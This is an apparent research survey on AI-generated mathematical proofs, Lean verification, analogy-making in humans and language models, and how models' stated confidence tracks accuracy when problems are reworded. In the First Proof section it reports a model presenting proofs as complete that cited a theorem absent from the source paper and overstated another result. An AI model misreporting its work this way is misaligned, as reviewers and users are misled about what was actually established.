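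Before release, Gemini 3 Deep Think also checked every answer, using a prompt to act as a journal referee and return one of three verdicts. It rejected an answer to problem 3 as wrong. Of the remaining 12, it revised two that it judged fixable and passed ten as correct, which the prompt defined as flawless and completely rigorous. The experts later judged eight of those ten correct, along with one of the two revised answers. The other revised answer, Aletheia A's proof for problem 7, relied on a rule about Euler characteristics without the finiteness assumption that the rule needs. Aletheia A and the checker shared a base model, so they may well have tended to miss the same errors.

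A stricter checker can find that error. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI agent examined the proof step by step and rejected it in nine of ten runs. The researchers had made the task easier by cutting the proof to the first of its two arguments and stating one condition explicitly. The agent also accepted Aletheia B's valid proof of the same result, after raising and dismissing two objections.

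None of the seven experts found an error in the proof for problem 8, but they disagreed about whether some sketchy steps needed minor revisions or made the proof incomplete. So even in mathematics, whether an answer is scored 1 or 0 can depend on how much detail the scorer expects.

### First Proof in June 2026

The organisers ran and graded the second batch themselves. They gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three university systems that call commercial models many times (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). About 30 specialists refereed the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, a threshold that Scientific American called "somewhat murky". Seventeen answers (44%) passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer.

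| System | Main model | Answers | Passed | Admitted a gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 1 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | 3 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil lost one answer to technical faults, which also disrupted some of Momus's runs, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. The column of admitted gaps counts the answers that, according to the editors' summaries, included a statement that they were incomplete. All five of these answers failed, so the admissions were useful, but they covered only five of the 22 failures. A reader who discarded those five would have been left with 34 answers, half of them good.

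Some of the other failed answers looked like complete proofs. ChatGPT's answer to problem 4, in metric geometry, quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the result from it in a few lines, but Guth's paper contains no such theorem. Its answer to problem 5, about a randomly driven equation, was presented as a complete proof but cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting this error. ChatGPT's prompt may have contributed, since it included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Two systems built on the same model did report gaps in their answers to these two problems, but there are too few cases to attribute the difference to the prompt.

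How thorough a proof looked was a poor guide to whether it was correct. The referees repeatedly found proofs that worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the hardest step only by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain it. A reader deciding how far to trust a long proof can learn more from the amount of detail at its most difficult point than from the average.

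Problem 3 was the problem in the batch most like the unit distance problem. Some coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. The problem asks for which p the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had made progress by noticing a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. Three of the four answers missed this connection, according to the reports on them. ProofCouncil's answer passed because of other new results, but its main tool was the conjecture in a slightly different form. If ProofCouncil had recognised this, it could have used a known theorem to cover every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

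Systems did best when a similar proof already existed. Three solved problem 2 by adapting a recent paper on Möbius bands, and two of them didn't cite it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Nature that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in proof ideas. The unit distance result shows that a model can sometimes solve such a problem, but claims far from existing work ordinarily deserve less confidence in mathematics, as they do in medicine.

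### Seven hundred Erdős problems

All the First Proof questions had short proofs that somebody already knew. Open problems come with no such assurance. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker let through 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and the right confidence in one of these depends on what exactly it is confidence in:

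| Claim about an answer that passed the built-in checker | True for | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| It also answers the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |
| It also solves at least part of the problem for the first time, as far as anyone knows | 5 | 2.5% |

The count fell from 63 to 13 because 50 valid proofs interpreted their problems in ways Erdős had not intended, often ways that made the problems trivial. Aletheia had not seen the website's conventions and confused different legitimate meanings of technical terms. On problem 75, it solved a non-trivial question exactly as the website stated it, but the statement contained a mistake that the website had accurately copied from one of Erdős's own papers.

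The last row was the hardest to establish. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions, but literature searches cut that to five. Problem 1089 was listed as open on the website even though a 1981 paper had answered it in an offhand remark. The team judged that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself.

### What a Lean proof settles

By the autumn of 2026, the most prominent AI proofs came with versions in Lean, the proof-checking language. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) covers the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A model found the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) discusses a result, also with a Lean proof, that refuted the hypothesis that the logic problem 3-SAT takes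 exponential time. In November, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI each released proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

Once Lean has accepted every step of these proofs, readers don't need to rely on the model's confidence, whether it would have put its chances at 60% or 99%. Referees also don't have to decide whether a sketchy passage counts as a minor flaw. Claims that need an experiment can't be checked this way.

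It also does not carry over to what a model writes about the result. The proof that VP ≠ VNP leaves P versus NP open. The 3-SAT result refutes a hypothesis that many theorems relied on to show that other problems are hard. Those theorems lose their support, but the problems may still be hard. A model that explains such consequences in ordinary prose is making new claims, and it needs to state its confidence in them separately.

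Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Feng and colleagues stress that this takes an expert, and that Lean would not have caught the misread Erdős problems or the solutions already in the literature. But Lean makes the expert's job much easier when a claim connects two fields. To read the formal statement of the unit distance result, an overseer needs to know some plane geometry and some Lean, but not the number theory, which appears only in the proof, which Lean checks.

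People still have to read the formal statement carefully. Morrison specifies in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that the formal version uses ordinary straight-line distance and not the "sup-metric", which takes the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two points. Under the sup-metric, the conjecture is false for a trivial reason. Half of the n points can go on a vertical line and the other half on a parallel line one unit to the right, all at heights between 0 and 1. Every point on the left is then at distance 1 from every point on the right, which makes n²/4 pairs. A model that chose the wrong definition could prove this in a few lines of valid Lean and be rightly certain of the proof, without having answered Erdős's question.

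## Analogy experiments with people and language models

Some of the mathematicians who might have refuted the unit distance conjecture knew most of the ingredients but never combined them. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure for decades using much simpler analogies, and have recently given language models similar tests. People mostly fail to notice distant analogies. Models produce them on request, but many of the mappings are faulty, and researchers have tested very few of the resulting ideas in practice.

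### Structure-mapping theory

Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, describes how an analogy carries knowledge from a source field to a target field. The theory distinguishes objects, attributes and relations (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026, *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*). An *object* is anything that functions as a whole, such as a planet. An *attribute* describes one object (the sun is yellow), and a *relation* connects two or more objects (the sun attracts the planet). An analogy carries over relations but not attributes.

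The theory adds two rules. The mapping has to be one-to-one, so the nucleus of an atom can't stand for the sun in one relation and for a planet in the next. People also prefer a connected system of relations, in which some explain others, to a collection of separate matches. Gentner's best-known example compares the atom to the solar system:

| Solar system | Atom | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
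| The sun is yellow | – | No, it is an attribute |
| The sun is hotter than the planets | – | No, it explains nothing else in the system |
| The sun attracts the planets | The nucleus attracts the electrons | Yes |
| The sun is much heavier than the planets | The nucleus is much heavier than the electrons | Yes |
| Because of these two facts, the planets circle the sun | Because of these two facts, the electrons circle the nucleus | Yes |

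The conclusion in the bottom row is wrong. According to the physics of 1900, a circling electron would give off light, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in far less than a millionth of a second. A planet can also orbit at any distance, but an atom's electrons can have only certain energies, which is why a glowing gas has spectral lines.

Nothing in the mapping shows that the conclusion is false. The objects correspond one to one, and the two relations that support the conclusion hold in both the source and the target. The missing fact is that circling charges radiate, which belongs to the target field and has no useful counterpart in the source. A connected mapping deserves more confidence than a list of loose resemblances, but it also makes a false conclusion more convincing.

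### The radiation problem

A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used this puzzle in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). About 10% of students solved it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress, but the roads to it were mined and a large force would set off the explosives. He split his army into small groups, which arrived by different roads at the same time. About 30% of these students solved the medical problem, and about 75% did once the researchers told them to use the story. On these figures, about 45% of them could use the analogy but had not noticed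 it, even though they had just read the story.

Surface details seem to bring earlier stories to mind. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people read about a hawk that stops a hunter's attacks by giving him some of her feathers. A later story about an eagle and a sportsman was more likely to remind them of it than one about a small country that stops a neighbour's missile attacks by offering to sell it computers. Yet they rated the story about the two countries as the sounder match. Expertise helps people look past surface details. Asked what a floating balloon is like, novices tend to name a kite or a leaf, while geoscientists name things that rise for the same reason, such as warm water in a cold sea.

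If most people miss an analogy minutes after reading its source, experts in one field will miss many that depend on another field's literature. So when nobody has published a link between two fields, a model should treat that as only weak evidence that anyone has considered and rejected it.

### The letter-string dispute

If abcd changes to abce, most people say ijkl should change to ijkm, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022; journal version 2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and 57 students. Harder versions reversed the second string, doubled its letters or used numbers instead. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. It also did well on number grids, a result that de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed for the open-weights model Mixtral-8x7B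 in a replication with the same title. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training for the task.

Critics suspected that the model was drawing on similar puzzles in its training data. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) argued that a model with a general ability should do equally well with any alphabet, and tested GPT-3 on altered ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested 263 people and three models on alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and on invented alphabets of symbols.

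On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, but the models' accuracy fell, most steeply with symbols. On the most complicated problems, accuracy was low for both people (26%) and the models (8% to 20%), so the clearest evidence comes from the simplest ones.

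Lewis and Mitchell also changed the number grids, in which the solver works out the missing entry from patterns in the rows and columns. In the original study, the blank cell was always at the bottom right.

| Version of the grid problems | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Blank cell in a random position | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |

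In a third kind of problem, the solver reads a story and chooses which of two others is the better analogy to it. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that in the original data, GPT-4 was right 16 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 11 out of 18 when it came second. In their own experiments, the order again affected GPT-4 but not people.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attribute the failures on shuffled alphabets to difficulty with counting. To see how abcd became abce in such an alphabet, a solver has to find the distance between two letters in an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 got such distances right only 10.8% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, but that is easier than finding the distance between two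 letters.

GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the shuffled-alphabet problems. A version that could run code did about as well as people by writing programs to look up the letters' positions. When the researchers told this version not to run code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped much less.

This is good evidence against the view that GPT-4 could only repeat familiar patterns, since nobody had told it to turn letters into positions. But Webb and colleagues first posted their reply in April 2024, before Lewis and Mitchell's larger study, and the reply's new data cover only the letter strings. Counting does not explain the other failures, because moving the blank cell or swapping two stories adds nothing to count.

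Lewis and Mitchell's data show that the models' accuracy depended on features unrelated to an analogy's structure, not that the models were incapable of analogy. For calibration, this dependence matters more than whether the models' successes count as reasoning. A model that solves 81% of grids in one layout and 48% in another needs a different level of confidence for each layout, even though the problems have the same structure. The next section covers whether models make such adjustments.

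Much stronger models have replaced all of these. Many now reason at length before answering, which Lewis and Mitchell left for later work, and can run code, which removes the counting obstacle. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison using a different task. Models rated 20 candidate stories by how closely each paralleled a given story, and a score of 1 meant that all the true parallels ranked above the other candidates. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 0.35. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models, but even these two could recognise most of the parallels between stories with different settings and characters.

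### Finding a relation and applying it

People have more trouble finding the relation behind an analogy than applying it, as the students in the radiation experiments showed when they got the hint. Models can fail at either step. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied three open models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using incomplete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". To isolate errors in using the analogy, they kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts, and dropped any that it could complete without the first pair.

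The researchers then tried two repairs on the wrong answers:

1. They replaced the first pair with another author and book (or whatever the relation was) from an analogy that the model had completed correctly. This fixed between 32% and 38% of the errors, which suggests that the model had not extracted the relation from the original pair.
2. For the remaining errors, they copied the model's internal representation of the second item, Jane Austen in the example, onto the word "as". This fixed another 26% to 38% of what was left. In these cases the model had apparently encoded the relation but failed to pass it on to the new item.

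The second range is probably generous, because the researchers reported whichever combination of layers worked best. Even so, between 38% and 50% of the original errors remained after both repairs. A model that correctly explains what two fields have in common may therefore still draw the wrong conclusion about the target field, so a good explanation is not enough reason to trust the conclusion.

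In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in tiny models trained from scratch. The training data described two sets of made-up objects with the same relations among them, and the test was to name an object's counterpart in the other set. The models first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two together, and only later learned to find counterparts. By then, their internal representations of the two sets formed matching patterns, and the models got from an object to its counterpart by adding roughly the same vector each time. Larger models were not reliably better at this, although the training settings may explain why. Pretrained language models showed similar patterns.

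If a model represents a relation internally without using it, its internal states might give an overseer a better confidence estimate than its answer does. McGovern and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal states of Llama 3 models to find parallel phrases in Augustine's sermons. The classifier scored 0.93, while prompting the models scored less than 0.2. However, a rule that used only the distance between two phrases in the text scored 0.98, so the classifier may have learned little more than that parallel phrases are close together. On the story parallels, where this shortcut was not available, the classifier and the prompted models both scored about 0.35.

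### Asking models for distant analogies

All of these tests supply both halves of the analogy, or most of them, but a model proposing a cross-field claim has to construct the mapping itself. Liu and colleagues had 140 people and seven models invent new features for everyday products. In one condition, each product came with a random source of inspiration, such as an octopus, an orchestra or a pickle. In the other, they started from a user need. About ten members of the public rated each idea for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether it deserved investment. The models included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

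The researchers measured the distance between product and source by comparing their Wikipedia articles. Both people and models produced more original ideas from more distant pairs. Random sources helped people at almost any distance, but they helped o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two best models, only in the more distant half of the pairs, and by just 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

The main analysis relates distance only to originality, so it is less clear whether usefulness falls with distance. Raters judged original ideas to be about as useful as others (the correlation between originality and usefulness was −0.08) but much less feasible (−0.74). They apparently thought many of the most original ideas would be useful if they could be built.

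The usefulness of people's ideas also depended on what they took from the source. One participant turned a pickle into a green desk that smells of vinegar and leaks juice, which scored 4.78 out of 5 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. In Gentner's terms, this person carried over attributes, while models more often carried over relations, as in a pickle-inspired car with capsules of brine that seal scratches and a cactus-inspired backpack that collects drinking water from the air. Among the human ideas, those that a single researcher judged more structural got higher ratings for usefulness. We can't tell from any of these ratings whether the backpack would collect enough water to drink.

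Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, checked the mappings themselves. The task in their benchmark, KOMBINE, is to write a chain of facts about each of two unrelated, randomly chosen things, using the same relations in both chains. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 answered that a whale's skin hosts barnacles, which feed on plankton, and that a mattress's cover hosts dust mites, which feed on skin flakes. It then proposed a drone that grooms whales, by analogy with a vacuum cleaner used on a mattress.

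An analogy in KOMBINE is valid if all its facts are true and the relations match. Across 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 53.4% of the analogies were valid, compared with 32.9% for 75 people recruited online. A typical model should have been only about 53% confident that its analogy met even these basic conditions. A model that chooses its own source field might do better, since two things picked at random may have no good analogy between them. The 53% figure is approximate because three language models judged the analogies, and even when all three agreed, they matched human opinion only 75% of the time.

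Valid mappings can also support poor inferences. Dust mites eat what the sleeper sheds, so vacuuming a mattress removes their food along with the mites. Barnacles get their food from the sea, so grooming the whale doesn't remove it. The relation "feeds on" holds in both cases, but cleaning works for partly different reasons.

### How alike models' analogies are

Language models tend to draw their analogies from the same subjects. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for ten distinct analogies to each of many short texts, most of which contained metaphors. A model's ten answers to a text typically fell into only about two groups by subject. Grok-4.5's answers were the most varied, with an average of 3.5 groups. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", common answers involved books and quiet rivers.

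Models from different companies also produced similar analogies. Those from Grok-4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similarity score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods for increasing variety often lowered quality, at least according to GPT-4o-mini, the small model that rated it.

KOMBINE, which gives models both sides of the analogy, shows much less overlap. When models invented concepts through analogies, 2.6% of the concepts shared two or more properties with another model's concept for the same pair. The share was 37.3% when models were asked to merge the pair into one new concept. Across both tasks, two models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as two from different companies. If several models suggest the same source field for a problem, their agreement may reflect shared tendencies and should add little confidence, especially when the same company made them all.

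Asking a model to map an analogy explicitly seems to widen its search for solutions. Shen, Druckmann and Zou had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash list the objects and relations in a research problem, find a problem in another field with some of the same relations, and look there for a solution. A language model with access to relevant papers judged 50% to 69% of the resulting solutions novel, depending on which model proposed them. The range was 22% to 38% when the researchers asked for solutions from other fields without an analogy, and below 10% when they asked only for solutions. Human raters judged the analogy-based solution more novel in 78% of comparisons with the plain cross-field ones, and considered it a reasonable approach 67% of the time.

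One of these analogies compares an implant that releases a cancer drug to a leaking underground storage tank. The drug corresponds to the contaminant and healthy tissue to protected water, and the proposed solution is software that predicts how pollution spreads through groundwater. The equations for how a substance spreads may well apply to the drug too, but the published mapping has no counterpart for the tumour. Environmental engineers want to keep the chemical from reaching anything, so their goal doesn't suit an implant meant to deliver plenty of the drug to one place.

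### From judged quality to tested truth

A rater who calls an idea reasonable is predicting that it could work, and a later section examines how reliable experts' ratings are. Shen, Druckmann and Zou also turned some of the ideas into analogy-based solutions to four biomedical problems. One solution, which predicts how cells respond when researchers disturb them, improved on existing methods nearly 13-fold by some measures. Another beat every method they compared it with at detecting communication between cells, and a third set records on two datasets about short strands of genetic material. The evidence for the fourth is weaker because, although its estimates of which brain regions interact correlated well with those of published methods (0.729), those methods could also be wrong.

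These results are better evidence than any number of novelty ratings, but they don't give a success rate, because the procedure can generate 150 solutions to a single problem and nobody has built the rest. They are also evidence for the solution rather than the analogy, since a method borrowed from another field can work for reasons unrelated to the mapping that suggested it.

Ideas that scientists have already carried from one field to another provide a larger sample. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, collected thousands of them from citations, using three conditions:

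- The two papers share no topic, in a classification with about 4,500 topics.
- Their problems have at least two pairs of corresponding objects and at least one relation that holds in both.
- The source paper's method, finding or formulation, carried through that mapping, helps to solve the target problem.

For example, the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, which learn to generate data such as images, drew on a 1997 paper in statistical physics. The data correspond to a physical system's initial state, and simple random noise corresponds to its final state. The relation shared by both fields is that a process converts one into the other.

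The second condition is easy to meet. The sun is hotter than a planet and coffee is hotter than ice cream, so these two pairs of objects already share a relation. The definition therefore relies on the requirement of usefulness to exclude trivial analogies. Jung and colleagues looked for evidence of usefulness in the text of the citing papers. A language model read the sentences in which one paper cited the other, and a second check tested whether the citing paper had actually used the idea. The first reading alone eliminated about 91% of the citations between papers with no common topic.

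Most of those citations only gave background, so the 91% is not a failure rate for cross-field ideas. The collection also can't be used to estimate a base rate, because ideas that scientists tried and abandoned seldom leave a citation.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether software could find the source paper among 151 candidates, given only a description of the target problem. The best of eleven search tools ranked it in the top ten 26% of the time, versus about 7% for random guessing. A language model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, did so 81% of the time. But the target papers date from 2010 to 2025, so the model may have been trained on many of them, including the passages that explain what each paper borrowed. Its success rate could be much lower for links that nobody has made yet.

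## Stated confidence when a familiar problem is given an unfamiliar form

When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank cell in their grid puzzles, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 points. A calibrated model's average confidence would have fallen by as much. Many researchers have measured how much rewording or disguising a problem lowers models' accuracy, but few have also recorded confidence. The results so far suggest that confidence often falls too little, which is a concern for cross-field claims because they put familiar ideas into unfamiliar settings.

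### Graph colouring in two vocabularies

A graph has four nodes, with links between 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. The goal is to use as few colours as possible while giving linked nodes different colours. Two are enough, one for nodes 1 and 2 and another for nodes 3 and 4. In another version of the problem, a teacher wants to divide four students into as few groups as possible, with no friends in the same group. Students 1 and 3 are friends, as are 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. Students correspond to nodes, friendships to links and groups to colours, so the solution is the same.

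In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) wrote 150 random graph-colouring problems in textbook form and in three everyday "costumes", including the student groups. They also wrote versions with the rule inverted, so that nodes *without* a link needed different colours, and swapped the linked and unlinked pairs to keep the solution the same. GPT-4o either reasoned step by step or translated the problem into a program for an exact solver. The table gives the share of problems it solved optimally.

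| Form of the problem | Step-by-step reasoning | Program for a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 60.7% | 56.0% |
| Everyday costumes (average of three) | 54.2% | 12.2% |
| Inverted rule | 1.3% | 14.7% |

Disguising the problems in everyday terms lowered GPT-4o's score by only 6.5 points when it did the reasoning itself, but by nearly 44 points when it only had to translate them into mathematics. Translation is the part of the task most like making a cross-field claim, although some of the failures may have been ordinary programming errors. Qwen3-32B, reasoning step by step, scored 16 points higher with the disguises than without them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed no systematic loss, but its accuracy still varied a lot between versions of the problems. Much stronger models have appeared since.

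Duchnowski and his co-authors measured only accuracy. To detect miscalibration, they would also have needed the model's stated confidence in its answer to each version of each problem. Suppose GPT-4o had stated 56% every time it wrote a program. It would have been calibrated on the textbook versions and 44 points overconfident on the costumed ones. Its expected Brier score on the costumed versions would have been 0.30, compared with 0.11 if it had stated 12%.

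The two forms also need separate scores. If a test contained equal numbers of textbook problems and problems in an unfamiliar form, a model that stated 34% confidence for all of them would look perfectly calibrated overall, even though its confidence would be 22 points too low on the textbook problems and 22 points too high on the others.

### Confidence and accuracy on matched versions

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) measured both confidence and accuracy on French text, comparing original inputs with lightly and heavily altered versions. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was between 40% and 50%, it averaged about 46% on both the original and the heavily altered inputs, but accuracy was 50.91% on the originals and 33.58% on the heavily altered ones. Above 80% confidence, the alterations made little difference, so the problem was limited to some of the less certain predictions.

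*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that putting text in capital letters lowered a small decision-making model's accuracy from 68% to 50%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted to ordinary text brought the error back down to 0.169, and one fitted to the capitalized text brought it down to 0.116. A model that is well calibrated on familiar inputs may not be well calibrated on unfamiliar ones. A fine-tuned version of the model had an error of 0.056 on ordinary text but 0.202 on capitalized text.

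Misleading names can reduce a model's accuracy more than meaningless ones. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked models to predict the output of short programs after changing the names of variables and functions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with names that suggested the wrong purpose. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%, respectively. Cross-field claims carry a similar risk, since words like "fitness" and "energy" bring associations from one field that may be wrong in another. The researchers also recorded the models' confidence, but they rescaled it separately for each version of the programs, which removes any overall drop in confidence between versions.

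Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They reworded the instructions but not the questions, for example changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Stated confidence hardly changed, scoring 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on a set of general factual questions, on a scale where 1 means no variation.

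Stated confidence was almost as steady when the model gave a different answer, and seemed to depend mainly on the question. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the stated confidence in answers with different meanings. On their measure of sensitivity, where 0 means that confidence does not change with the answer's meaning, stated confidence scored 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on the factual ones.

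A model can score well on ordinary calibration measures even when its confidence reflects only how difficult the question is, regardless of the answer. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built an estimator that used each question's difficulty but ignored the answer. Its calibration error was only 0.01, and its discrimination score was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet it was useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. A model with this weakness could give similar confidence to two rival mappings between the same fields.

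Steady confidence is desirable only if accuracy is steady too. Xia and colleagues compared confidence only across instructions that led to equivalent answers, so their results don't show what happens when an unfamiliar form makes the model wrong. Other experiments suggest that this happens often. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics, logic and programming problems for eight models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the original wording, the models' accuracies ranged from 43.7% to 63.6%. Choosing the best wording for each problem afterwards raised the range to 80.0–86.4%. Having several attempts explains part of the gain, but extra attempts at the original wording helped much less.

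That gain required knowing which answers were right. When GPT-4o chose the rewrites just by reading the problems, accuracy on the rewritten ones fell by 5.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy, but this result suggests that models may have trouble predicting which form of a problem they are more likely to solve.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Confidence also fails to keep up with changes in accuracy when questions differ in difficulty, not just wording. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study with a preregistered main analysis plan, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

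One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies difficulty without changing the task. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then predicts the age at death. It also gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability for any prediction can be calculated from US government life tables.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
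|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the easiest and hardest versions, the actual probability fell by 82 points, but confidence fell by only 46. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, as people tend to be. The simplest explanation for this *hard-easy effect*, which doesn't require vanity or any other motive, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If confidence changes less than accuracy does, it ends up too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high.

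Stated confidence tracked difficulty much better in some models than in others. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4), compared with 0.48 for six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. Haiku's overconfidence grew by almost one point for every point of difficulty, so its stated confidence barely changed as the problems got harder. Stronger models have since replaced all 11, so these averages may overstate the problem in current models.

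In another respect, though, LifeEval is a lenient test. The question states the margin, so its wording shows that predicting a death to within one year is hard, whereas the wording of a disguised problem doesn't reveal its difficulty.

### Familiar wording

A problem may seem easy because its wording is familiar. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this familiarity is a useful guide. They measured a model's confidence by averaging the probability it assigned to each token of a question, given the preceding text. This average poorly predicted whether Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters would succeed. They conclude that it mainly reflects how familiar the language is, not whether the model can solve the problem. An easy sum in odd phrasing could therefore score lower than an unsolved conjecture in textbook prose.

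The smallest model's stated confidence was unreliable. It got 13.79% of the mathematics questions right and had a calibration error of 0.77. But this doesn't prove that the model based its stated confidence on familiar wording.

There is better evidence that models can answer a problem from familiarity. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that when researchers deleted the question from mathematics problems, models still gave the original answer 20% to 40% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 36.61% of the time. Some repeated exactly the reasoning they had given for the complete problem. Memorisation probably explains part of this, although there is often only one obvious thing to work out from the figures in a word problem.

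Models can also follow a familiar procedure after a change to the problem has made it inappropriate. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school mathematics problems in graded steps and gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled rewording well, and the models reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing. But all four tended to calculate an answer even when a problem rested on an impossible premise.

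Neither experiment measured stated confidence. Familiar wording plausibly makes models overconfident, but nobody seems to have shown this by changing only the wording of a problem and finding that stated confidence and accuracy diverge.

### What the model registers and what it states

A model's internal state may reflect a problem's difficulty even when its stated confidence is no lower. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. At each stage of processing, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

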